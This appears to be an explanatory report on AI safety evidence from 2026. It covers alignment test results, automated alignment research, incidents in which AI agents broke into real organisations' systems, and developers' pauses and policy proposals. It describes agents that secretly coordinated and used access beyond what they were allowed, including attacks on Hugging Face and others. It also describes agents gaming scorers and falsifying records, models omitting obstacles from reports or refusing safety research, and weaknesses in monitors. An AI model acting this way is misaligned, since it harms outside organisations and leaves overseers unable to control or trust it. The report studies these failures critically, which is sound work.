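One remedy is to make tests resemble ordinary work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report released with the model, describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article from a software security company, reports that Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, about one for every 1,600 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. In one case, Astra extracted a password-like credential and used it to read staff messages. In another, it changed a script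 to get past a safeguard.

The difference between 34 and 73 is too large to be due to chance. Developers generally rely on models' written reasoning to spot misbehaviour, as OpenAI did here. But Astra's reasoning reveals less than Sol's did, so part of the fall may come from misbehaviour that was harder to detect.

There is also a limit to how realistic tests can safely be, because agents given working tools can affect the world outside the test. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had to contain one of its own tests after agents acted against real people and organisations.

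### Opposite results for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI described Astra as better aligned than Sol, and most of its own tests support that. One test checked whether the model would try to get round a second AI model's refusal to permit an action. Another checked how the model responded to a warning or an access restriction in office software. Another used extremely hard hacking exercises, with a second, easier target hidden in the equipment that ran the test. A well-behaved model would leave that target alone however often it failed at the real task.

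OpenAI also gave each model a browsing task in which it had no internet connection, only a simulated message board full of improper instructions. In OpenAI's last test in the table, the models used email, sales and similar software under the rules about asking permission that users get by default.

| Behaviour tested | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a refusal | 5% | 0% |
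| Worked around a warning or barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked the hidden target | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions on the message board | 52% | 0% |
| Caused a misaligned outcome in office software | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Completed an unrequested supply-chain attack (UK AISI) | 6.3% | 29.2% |

The last row points the other way. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people rely on, so the harm spreads to whoever installs it. On 28 September 2026, UK AISI reported that Astra carried out such attacks in simulations without being asked to, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* gives the percentages, which are for a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off. Nothing outside the simulation was at risk.

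The missing filters don't explain why the results conflict, because OpenAI also tested how well the models respected restrictions without its usual safeguards. Skill may explain some of the conflict, since the percentages count completed attacks and Astra is a much better hacker than Sol. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Sol tried to attack in 40 runs out of 100 and succeeded in 6, while Astra tried in 32 and succeeded in 29. Astra would be less inclined to attack but nearly five times as likely to do damage, which matters more when deciding whether to build the next model.

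Another possibility is that Astra learned to avoid particular kinds of trap. The rates that fell to zero were for getting round the reviewer, attacking the hidden target and obeying the message board. Astra still failed fairly often in the broader tests, which covered warnings and office work. After a serious incident in July, OpenAI had closely studied behaviour like the attack on the hidden target. It says that it did not build training exercises to match that test, and that it wrote the tests of refusals and warnings after training had finished. So Astra's training carried over to some unfamiliar situations, but evidently not to UK AISI's.

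The hidden target involved only two planted services, and OpenAI warns that a rate of zero on it does not show that Astra would respect every limit. OpenAI expanded this warning six days after releasing the model.

### What the later reports add

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), in the summary that Mowshowitz relays, found GPT-6.2 Astra about as well aligned as GPT-6 Astra on most tests, but more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. Mowshowitz thinks equal scores mean losing ground, because he expects the problem to get harder and tests to become more misleading as models improve. That may be too pessimistic about one release, but omitting obstacles is a worrying fault in a model that does research, because the people who rely on its reports won't know what to check.

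In its report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", saying that it had become less certain after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 and its later report on Mythos 5.2 kept the rating at "low".

Neither word is a probability, so a reader can't compare "low" with a break-even risk of 1 or 7 per cent. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with the rating but complains that such judgements are "ultimately a function of vibes". Anthropic collects a lot of data and then decides whether the model has crossed a line. On biological weapons, he wants the company to make clear what result would have crossed it. The same request makes sense for alignment, because a company that sets the threshold after seeing the results can choose one that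 gives the conclusion it wants.

Developers also choose most of the tests, run them and decide what to publish. They have the best access to their models, but they also have a lot of money at stake in the results. Their tests still have some value. OpenAI published Astra's failures along with its successes, and Reuters reported in September that internal tests had led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. But the disagreement over supply-chain attacks shows why outsiders need to design their own tests.

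Other outside results are mixed. In July 2026 UK AISI reported cheating in all its tests of hacking ability. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, measured reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the task. *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, a UA.News article relaying a TechCrunch report, gives a rate of 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra over 25 scenarios and 4.1 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. Two models from other companies had much higher rates, 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

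If those figures are right, developers can do a lot about this fault, and some have done much less than others. Gray Swan says it pays for its public assessments and controls their conclusions. It has also worked with OpenAI on tests of Astra, so it isn't a complete outsider.

### AI systems as alignment researchers

A good test gives researchers a score to improve, and AI systems are increasingly able to improve it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten faults, including deception, inventing facts and telling users what they want to hear. Five copies of the model worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each copy would read earlier research and the other copies' results, propose a training method, and try it for about half an hour on a small model. It could not use a stronger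 model's answers as training data.

A separate program scored each method on three to five tests. For each test it calculated how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect one the method had closed:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A rise from 60 to 80 per cent, for example, closes half the gap. The program then took the geometric mean of these shares. With two tests, this is the square root of the two shares multiplied together. A method that closed 50 per cent of one gap and 8 per cent of the other would therefore score 20 per cent. A method scored zero if its result on any test was no better than before. The program also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

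The AI researchers reduced all ten faults. For every fault, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test the researchers had never seen. The gains held up on models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large, and mostly held up in simulated conversations of one to five turns designed to provoke bad behaviour. But the researchers did not remove every fault. In two comparisons on telling users what they want to hear, the full system closed only 23 and 29 per cent of the gap.

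Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers for ideas. The researchers had an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety, and each had up to eight hours to work out a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten faults. On all seven, the best AI method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The people submitted an idea without seeing how it performed, while the AI system's result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both improved the score and left the model's abilities intact, so the AI system had little to beat. The comparison is good evidence that a cheap automated search can find useful methods, but much weaker evidence about whose research judgement is better. The 28 people may also not have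 included the strongest researchers at frontier developers.

A smaller experiment is closer to what developers hope to do. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the resulting model scored 65 per cent on a simulated audit of the ten faults. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72. But Sonnet 5 had been working to raise that score, so the audit was no longer an independent check.

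A monitoring program flagged 39 of the AI researchers' 1,601 methods for cheating, mostly because a copy had resubmitted the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. In eight cases, a copy had tried to mislead the program that approved its plans. None of these methods became a reported result. The count includes only the cheating that the monitor caught, and Chen and colleagues warn that a model that pursued high scores more aggressively might tamper with the tests.

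### How productive safety research could become

Gan's model of delay depends on how quickly research makes AI safer, which no one had measured. Chen's study doesn't supply this rate, because a better test score on a small model can't be converted into a lower monthly chance of catastrophe. But it does help address one doubt about Gan's model, which was whether a company that put all its computing power into safety would run out of capable researchers.

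Running an AI as a researcher cost about $4 an hour, while the project paid its human participants $150 an hour. Thirty searches that started from a human idea did no better than thirty in which the AI chose the direction. The supply of researchers may soon stop being the main limit on research on faults that a quick test can measure.

Other faults will take longer to fix. Each experiment in the study took about half an hour of training, but some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. If each experiment took three days, five copies would need about three months to try 150 methods. Chen and colleagues fear that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. That would be a reason to pace AI development, since faster AI research would widen the gap between the two.

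Researchers have no test for some dangers. If half the risk from a new model came from faults they could measure, and they removed nine tenths of that half, a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe would fall to 5.5 per cent. However fast they worked, it could not fall below 5 per cent until someone found a way to measure the rest of the risk. Gan's basic assumption, that each month of safety research removes the same proportion of the danger, would fail well before the risk got that low.

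*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) examines a plan in which each AI system helps to align its successor. If the research produces no solution, the developers know that they have failed and can wait. The greater worry is research that looks convincing but contains errors neither people nor AI systems notice, which would lead the developers to go ahead with misplaced confidence. The paper argues that this could happen even if the AI system were honestly trying to help, because much alignment research consists of loosely defined tasks whose results are hard to check.

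Deliberate sabotage would make things worse, but testers have not found it so far. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* reports no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research in simulations where four frontier models worked as coding assistants inside an AI company. Two Claude models often refused to help with the research. Refusals are easier to notice than sabotage, but they are still an obstacle for anyone who plans to rely on these models.

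The gains from these methods may also fade. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the gains survive heavy reinforcement learning on other tasks, which Pachocki warns can undo good character. On the capability index they used, Sonnet 5 scored 156 and the version of Opus 4.8 it trained scored 158, so their success is weak evidence that the method would work on a far stronger model. A developer that relied on each model to align the next would need the method to keep working over many steps, and a fault that one model missed could remain in every later model.

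## Incidents in 2026: what models did outside their limits

In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real organisations' computer systems without being asked to. This happened during tests of hacking skill, in which testers switch off some of the safeguards that customers' versions have and tell a model to attack a practice target. The incidents are some of the best evidence so far on whether developers can notice and correct a dangerous fault in time, because staged tests cover only the situations that somebody thought to stage.

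### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which each AI agent had to break into a practice program and retrieve a hidden piece of text. An agent is a copy of a model that works through a task using software tools. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone, without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent.

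OpenAI found that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied some private test data to a public page. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that the agents had tampered with its public models and datasets. By 19 July agents had also gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

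OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes, by date, more than two months of warning signs at the company. On 12 May, during training, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in a service that agents shared for fetching software, asking the others for the file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became an unofficial message board. By 26 May agents had used it to help one another reach the internet. An OpenAI team saw some of this in late May, but the leaders who later handled the security response did not know what it meant.

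On 27 June an alarm led security staff to the message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI repaired the service, which happened to erase the message board, and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. By the next day the agents had built a new board.

The break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July. Hugging Face detected it with AI-assisted monitoring and announced it on 16 July, without knowing whose AI was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached its data. OpenAI did not connect its own agents with the attack until 20 July, 69 days after the first note. It told the public the following day.

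### What the agents were after

OpenAI puts much of the blame on reward hacking. ExploitGym's 898 tasks include 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have no solution. These 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. An agent that could not solve its task rarely gave up, and the longer it worked, the more likely it was to try something forbidden.

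METR's investigators, who read the agents' messages and reasoning, found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden text for any task. But they had also read a paper about the test, and concluded from it that the scorer would check how they had obtained the text. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Early accounts had made the behaviour sound fairly innocent. Fortune (2026) wrote in July that the agents were looking for test answers in Hugging Face's datasets and may not even have considered this cheating.

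Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task or unethical, but joined it anyway because they expected it to help the group. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon took part. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the first took as permission. A few agents refused to join, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

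Neither report found that the agents had goals unrelated to the test. METR found that they tried to falsify records of their actions, but the reasoning it saw about this concerned the automatic scorer, not people. That makes a deliberate revolt against human control an unlikely explanation. But an ordinary drive to score well was enough to cause the attack, which is less reassuring. When OpenAI reviewed its training records, it found that the model had increasingly probed its surroundings for weaknesses and shared data with other agents. Training had sometimes rewarded this behaviour.

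METR's account of the motive is fairly well supported, because it draws on the full records of about 1,300 agents. But OpenAI chose the dates, approved the questions, and could remove non-public information from the report. Three investigators spent six days at the company and had to use AI agents to read most of the records, and METR says such agents are often unreliable. The investigators also could not question the main model. Their remit did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, so the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's account of what went wrong with them.

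### Cases at Anthropic and UK AISI

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models gained access to the systems of three real organisations. The testers had told the models they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it on.

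Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It recognised in all four runs that the company was real, but carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems within about an hour and gave the model access to a security company's systems. An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

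A second search in August found a fourth case, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic disclosed this case on 9 September. It also reported then that Opus 4.7 had deleted some of its victim's records.

The case at UK AISI was different because the testers had deliberately switched on internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent invented several people and used them to press a software volunteer to accept malicious code, but the volunteer refused. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second outside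 tester announced further cases on the same day as AISI.

| Incident | Harm | Delay before discovery | Delay from discovery to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Access to 41 servers, theft of credentials and code | Up to 5 days for Hugging Face, 9 for OpenAI | 1 day for OpenAI |
| Claude models at three organisations, from April | Theft of credentials, access to user data, deletion of records | Up to about 3 months | 6 days |
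| Early Opus 4.6, January | Break-in to outside systems | About 7 months | 1 to 6 weeks |
| UK AISI's live-internet runs, 25–28 July | None found | Up to 3 days | 7 days |

Anthropic and UK AISI told the public about the main incidents within about a week of identifying them, but most of the incidents took much longer to discover. The first two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins either.

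### Learning or luck

Someone who defends building as a way to learn can point out that the known harm was limited and that the incidents exposed faults that staged tests had missed. Anthropic admits that its audits before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It has since simulated the Mythos 5 incident. In the simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of its stronger models whenever they use tools in training or tests. After the most serious alarms, it expects staff to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

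Some of this could have been learned without an accident. OpenAI already monitored the reasoning behind most of its internal coding work, but it had not extended this to its most dangerous tests, in which it asked models to hack. It could have decided to do so in May. OpenAI says its present monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in, though that estimate may be generous because it improved the system after studying this incident.

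A less favourable reading is that the companies did not know what their systems were doing, and that luck helped to keep the harm small. The way the attack on Hugging Face ended supports this. Around the start of 12 July, a large share of the agents' runs stopped together, including those of every central coordinator METR had identified, and METR does not know why. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on 13 July, six days before the alert that started OpenAI's investigation. UK AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people's vigilance.

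Anthropic's later work made its first report less reassuring. In July the company had said that its models believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were part of a simulation, and it had taken some encouragement from the research model's decision to stop. Its researchers then restarted the models from points in the records and changed what they saw. Mythos 5 kept attacking when the researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model usually carried on, so its original decision to stop may have been "a lucky outcome". Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed.

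The less favourable reading better fits the months before July. Neither company knew at the time that its models were reaching outside systems, except for an OpenAI team whose observation led to no effective action. It is harder to judge what the companies have learned since, but later incidents could provide evidence.

### What would count as progress

If the companies are learning, the time between a model's first forbidden action and its discovery should fall from months to hours. UK AISI stopped its runs within an hour of an alarm, but up to three days after the behaviour began. The alarm came from general security monitoring that was not designed to watch the test. Better monitors should help. Anthropic found that its new system for blocking actions as they happen reliably catches this behaviour. But a monitor that reads models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident,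 because the monitor also accepted the model's claims that it was in a simulation.

OpenAI's repair of 5 and 6 July did not stop the same kind of failure from happening again. It closed the routes the agents had used, but they found others within two days. OpenAI had trained the main model while the earlier message board existed, so the model may have learned to look for one. On 19 July a different unreleased model used keys that earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access to the software service. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine whether a developer's planned fixes would address the root causes. OpenAI has found likely causes in its training, but Anthropic could not identify a single cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning, which makes it harder to know how widely Anthropic's fixes will work.

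Infosecurity Magazine reports that OpenAI confirmed a further incident in September, involving a German wiki. A newly disclosed failure may be an old one, because companies have been searching old records. Outsiders need to know when the behaviour occurred, as well as when it was announced, to judge whether a repair worked.

Organisations also have to share what they learn in time for others to act on it. On 24 July Anthropic identified the incident in which Mythos 5 had attacked real systems. The next day, agents in UK AISI's exercise began acting against real people, and Mythos 5 took most of those actions. Anthropic published its findings on 30 July. An earlier warning might have led UK AISI to turn off internet access. But OpenAI had announced its own incident on 21 July, which already gave UK AISI a reason to reconsider that access, and the institute admits that it did not review its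 policy quickly enough as models improved.

Severity is the hardest of these measures to interpret because it depends on how often a model misbehaves and how much damage it can do. The drop in Anthropic's figure from 80 to 30 per cent would cut expected harm by about five eighths if each harmful action did the same damage. If the newer models could do three times as much damage per action, expected harm would be slightly higher than before. The improvement may also not carry over to real systems. In every case where the newer models acted harmfully, they had first written, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

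### What the known cases leave out

The public can count only the incidents that somebody discovered and disclosed. Anthropic's first search missed the January case, although the company was looking for this kind of event. Its later search covered about 481 million records and found nothing else as severe, which is reassuring about that company's past tests, but the search relied on Claude to review the 9.2 million records flagged by an automatic filter. A count of disclosures can also make the most open companies look the most dangerous, because a developer that had never searched its records might have no known incidents.

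Nobody can calculate a general failure rate from these cases without knowing how often models had the opportunity to misbehave. The partial figures vary widely. Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first search led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. At UK AISI, nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 included an unauthorised action, or about one in five. The institute had given the models open internet access and a very hard task, and some agents reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind, so the nine runs were not independent. Only about 1,200 of OpenAI's tens of thousands of agents used the message board, but most of those using it when the attack began joined in. A low overall rate may only mean that few models had both a reason and an opportunity to misbehave.

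Ordinary users rarely ask a model to attack anything, and their versions have more safeguards. OpenAI found that its usual instructions and software for customers could reduce attacks on outside systems more than a hundredfold in a repeat of the test. But developers use their newest models internally before releasing them to customers, sometimes without those protections, and a catastrophe could begin during that internal use.

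The modest damage is weak evidence about what would happen with a much more capable model, because even a careless developer would have caused only modest damage if its models could do no worse. The long delays are more worrying. OpenAI took ten weeks to understand what the agents were doing, even though they often described their plans in their reasoning. If a stronger model's plans were harder to see in its reasoning, the company would have to detect misbehavior faster and with poorer evidence.

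## Calls to slow down and what the companies did

Two months after the attack on Hugging Face, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said publicly that AI capabilities should advance more slowly. Others had been asking for this since 2023 but had not persuaded any leading developer to stop. In 2026 both companies stopped or delayed some of their work. Their decisions give some evidence of how far a developer will slow down when it has something to lose by it, though most of that evidence comes from the companies themselves.

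### Three public calls

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on dangers from powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories, who included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. No leading developer paused, and within months Musk had announced his own AI company, xAI.

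Two months after the letter, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that developers could agree to limit how much frontier capability grows each year. It also proposed an international body to inspect the largest projects, like the agency that inspects nuclear facilities. Developers never agreed on a limit.

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, organised by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton signed, as did people from outside the field, such as Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon. Unlike the 2023 letter, which set its limit at a specific model, GPT-4, the statement did not define the point at which a system becomes superintelligent. This made it easier to sign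 but would make a ban harder to enforce.

A few weeks later, OpenAI wrote that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them (Das, 2025, *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI*). It also said research should inform a decision on whether to slow development and study self-improving systems. The signatories had asked for a ban on developing superintelligence, but OpenAI spoke only of deploying it.

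*Pacing the Frontier*, the public call of July 2026, was about the speed of AI development. In September, Amodei linked to it in his own call for pacing. Altman agreed with him the same day, and Musk wrote "Dario is right". *Pacing the Frontier* therefore came closer than the earlier calls to winning over the people who run the companies.

### Whether a pause in 2023 would have been premature

Before July 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo judged that a pause in 2023 would have been premature. The attack on Hugging Face weakens their point that more powerful systems had done no significant harm, but it doesn't show that the letter's signatories were right. The pause they asked for could have ended in the autumn of 2023. If nobody had learned anything from it, similar models would probably have arrived some months later and misbehaved in the same way.

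Amodei says he opposed a slowdown at the time because the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

However, the signatories also asked the laboratories to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols that outside experts would audit, which did not require a capable model. In September 2026 Amodei was still asking companies for common standards and outside evaluators. In November OpenAI complained that it was making safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. Koh and Sanguanmoo are probably right about what alignment researchers could have learned in 2023, but a pause might still have helped to build institutions. Six months may have been too short for that, though the companies have still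 not finished the work after more than three years.

### What the companies stopped

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 committed the company to stop training more capable models if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Anthropic removed that promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Amodei has said that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so this exception could apply much of the time.

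OpenAI's first pause came in August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, while it secured their training environments. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It was reacting to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach "Critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its safety policy.

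The next pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI resumed training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and said it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which doesn't rule out routes that take more skill. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found several weaknesses earlier in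 the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so customers waited only a few weeks longer for a new model.

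Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy to obtain the model. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic also postponed the full internal use of one frontier model.

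| Company and month | What it stopped | How long | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | 2 weeks | Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | A model reached the internet |
| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | Results of internal tests |
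| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least 6 weeks | A higher standard of safety |
| Anthropic, November | General release of new frontier models | Until it detects misuse better | Risk of misuse |

OpenAI acted each time after something had gone wrong. Amodei says no incident or suspected incident prompted Anthropic's pretraining delay, which would make it the clearest case of a company slowing down as a precaution. But Anthropic's models had broken into real organisations' systems earlier in the year.

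### Why Amodei changed his mind

Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026 because models increasingly help to build their successors. This is one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down now. METR later found evidence of this speedup at Anthropic after reviewing internal data and interviewing staff. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that help from AI was much of the reason.

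His other reason is the attack on Hugging Face. He wants every frontier developer to behave as if the incident had happened to it.

He also expects more from the extra time than he did in 2023, because he considers today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the work he would do, including alignment, testing, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model).

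The September plan has three parts. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where competition law or other rules hinder this. Democratic governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Meanwhile, Amodei would keep restrictions on selling advanced chips to China so that the United States could slow down without losing its lead.

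He still rejects a complete halt, partly because it would delay AI's benefits. He feels their urgency personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. In November he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

This promise resembles the one that Anthropic removed in February, but it is harder to hold the company to because it depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe. The old policy tied a pause to particular safeguards, and outsiders could at least ask whether those existed.

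### The law Amodei wants

The November essay proposes five principles for legislation, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes in some detail:

- Companies would have to assess the risks before they trained an advanced model or used it internally.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models and could block unsafe ones.
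- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies.
- A powerful new model could not help develop a more advanced successor until 60 to 90 days had passed.
- Companies could not train or deploy models beyond certain levels of capability unless safety and security had improved to match.

Amodei wants a federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could set stricter rules in most areas, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). A company that complied with the law could still be sued for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care.

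The waiting period is meant to prevent runaway recursive self-improvement. If each new model must wait 14 days before it works on the next, there can be at most 26 generations in a year, however quickly the models work. A 60-day wait allows at most six, and a 90-day wait at most four. The wait makes a modest difference as long as a new generation takes months to build, but it would matter much more if AI could build its own successors within days.

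The rule limits how often capability can jump but not how far. People could also keep working on the next model during the wait, with help from older models. The rule therefore protects only weakly against step hazard, the danger that comes with each advance, unless developers use the wait to study the new model and act on what they find.

Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version voluntarily and may lengthen it. Safety, security and alignment research are exempt, and the company decides what counts. A 14-day rule would still allow twenty-six generations a year, far too many for people to examine properly, so the voluntary rule is mainly useful as a trial of the longer one.

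Mowshowitz, writing in thezvi, supports the principles on risk assessment and testing but doubts they would constrain a company determined to evade them. He points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53, a California AI law, while keeping a separate policy. He concludes that a company will, if it has to, submit one document for the law and use another in practice. He also says that evaluators have not received the full employee-like access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

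### OpenAI's proposal

A few hours after Amodei's November essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's own plan, *People must remain in control of the future*. It proposes limits on how much more intelligent than people a superintelligence may become. The limits could rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. Developers would also have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

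Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. Amodei mainly wants time for safety work to catch up, whereas OpenAI's limit could still apply after alignment had succeeded. OpenAI also says it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrendered humanity's control over its future. This is a considerable change from 2023, when the company argued that stopping forever was neither possible nor desirable. However, OpenAI does not name any finding that would make it give up building superintelligence.

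OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as though it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Pachocki admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer might therefore make a model much more capable without crossing a perplexity threshold. OpenAI would also use other evaluations, and it wants the main test for the first threshold to be whether people can still monitor the model.

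The plan is much weaker than Amodei's on enforcement. It relies on standards that companies share and does not say what the first limit would be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Altman calls it "a high-level idea" in a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces. Amodei has welcomed the perplexity figures as a step towards a common measure. The two proposals could work together, because a law that sets a threshold needs a way to measure it, and measurement has little effect unless a law backs it.

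### What outsiders can check

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, an article on a software engineering site, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wonders whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway.

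Some evidence suggests that the delay was real. Anthropic had already disclosed in its prospectus, filed on 26 October before it sold shares to the public, that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so Tech Trenches accepts that the company postponed something. Another commenter expects that an employee would expose a fake delay. But neither argument shows how much work on capabilities stopped, because a company can use the chips freed by a delay to improve its existing models.

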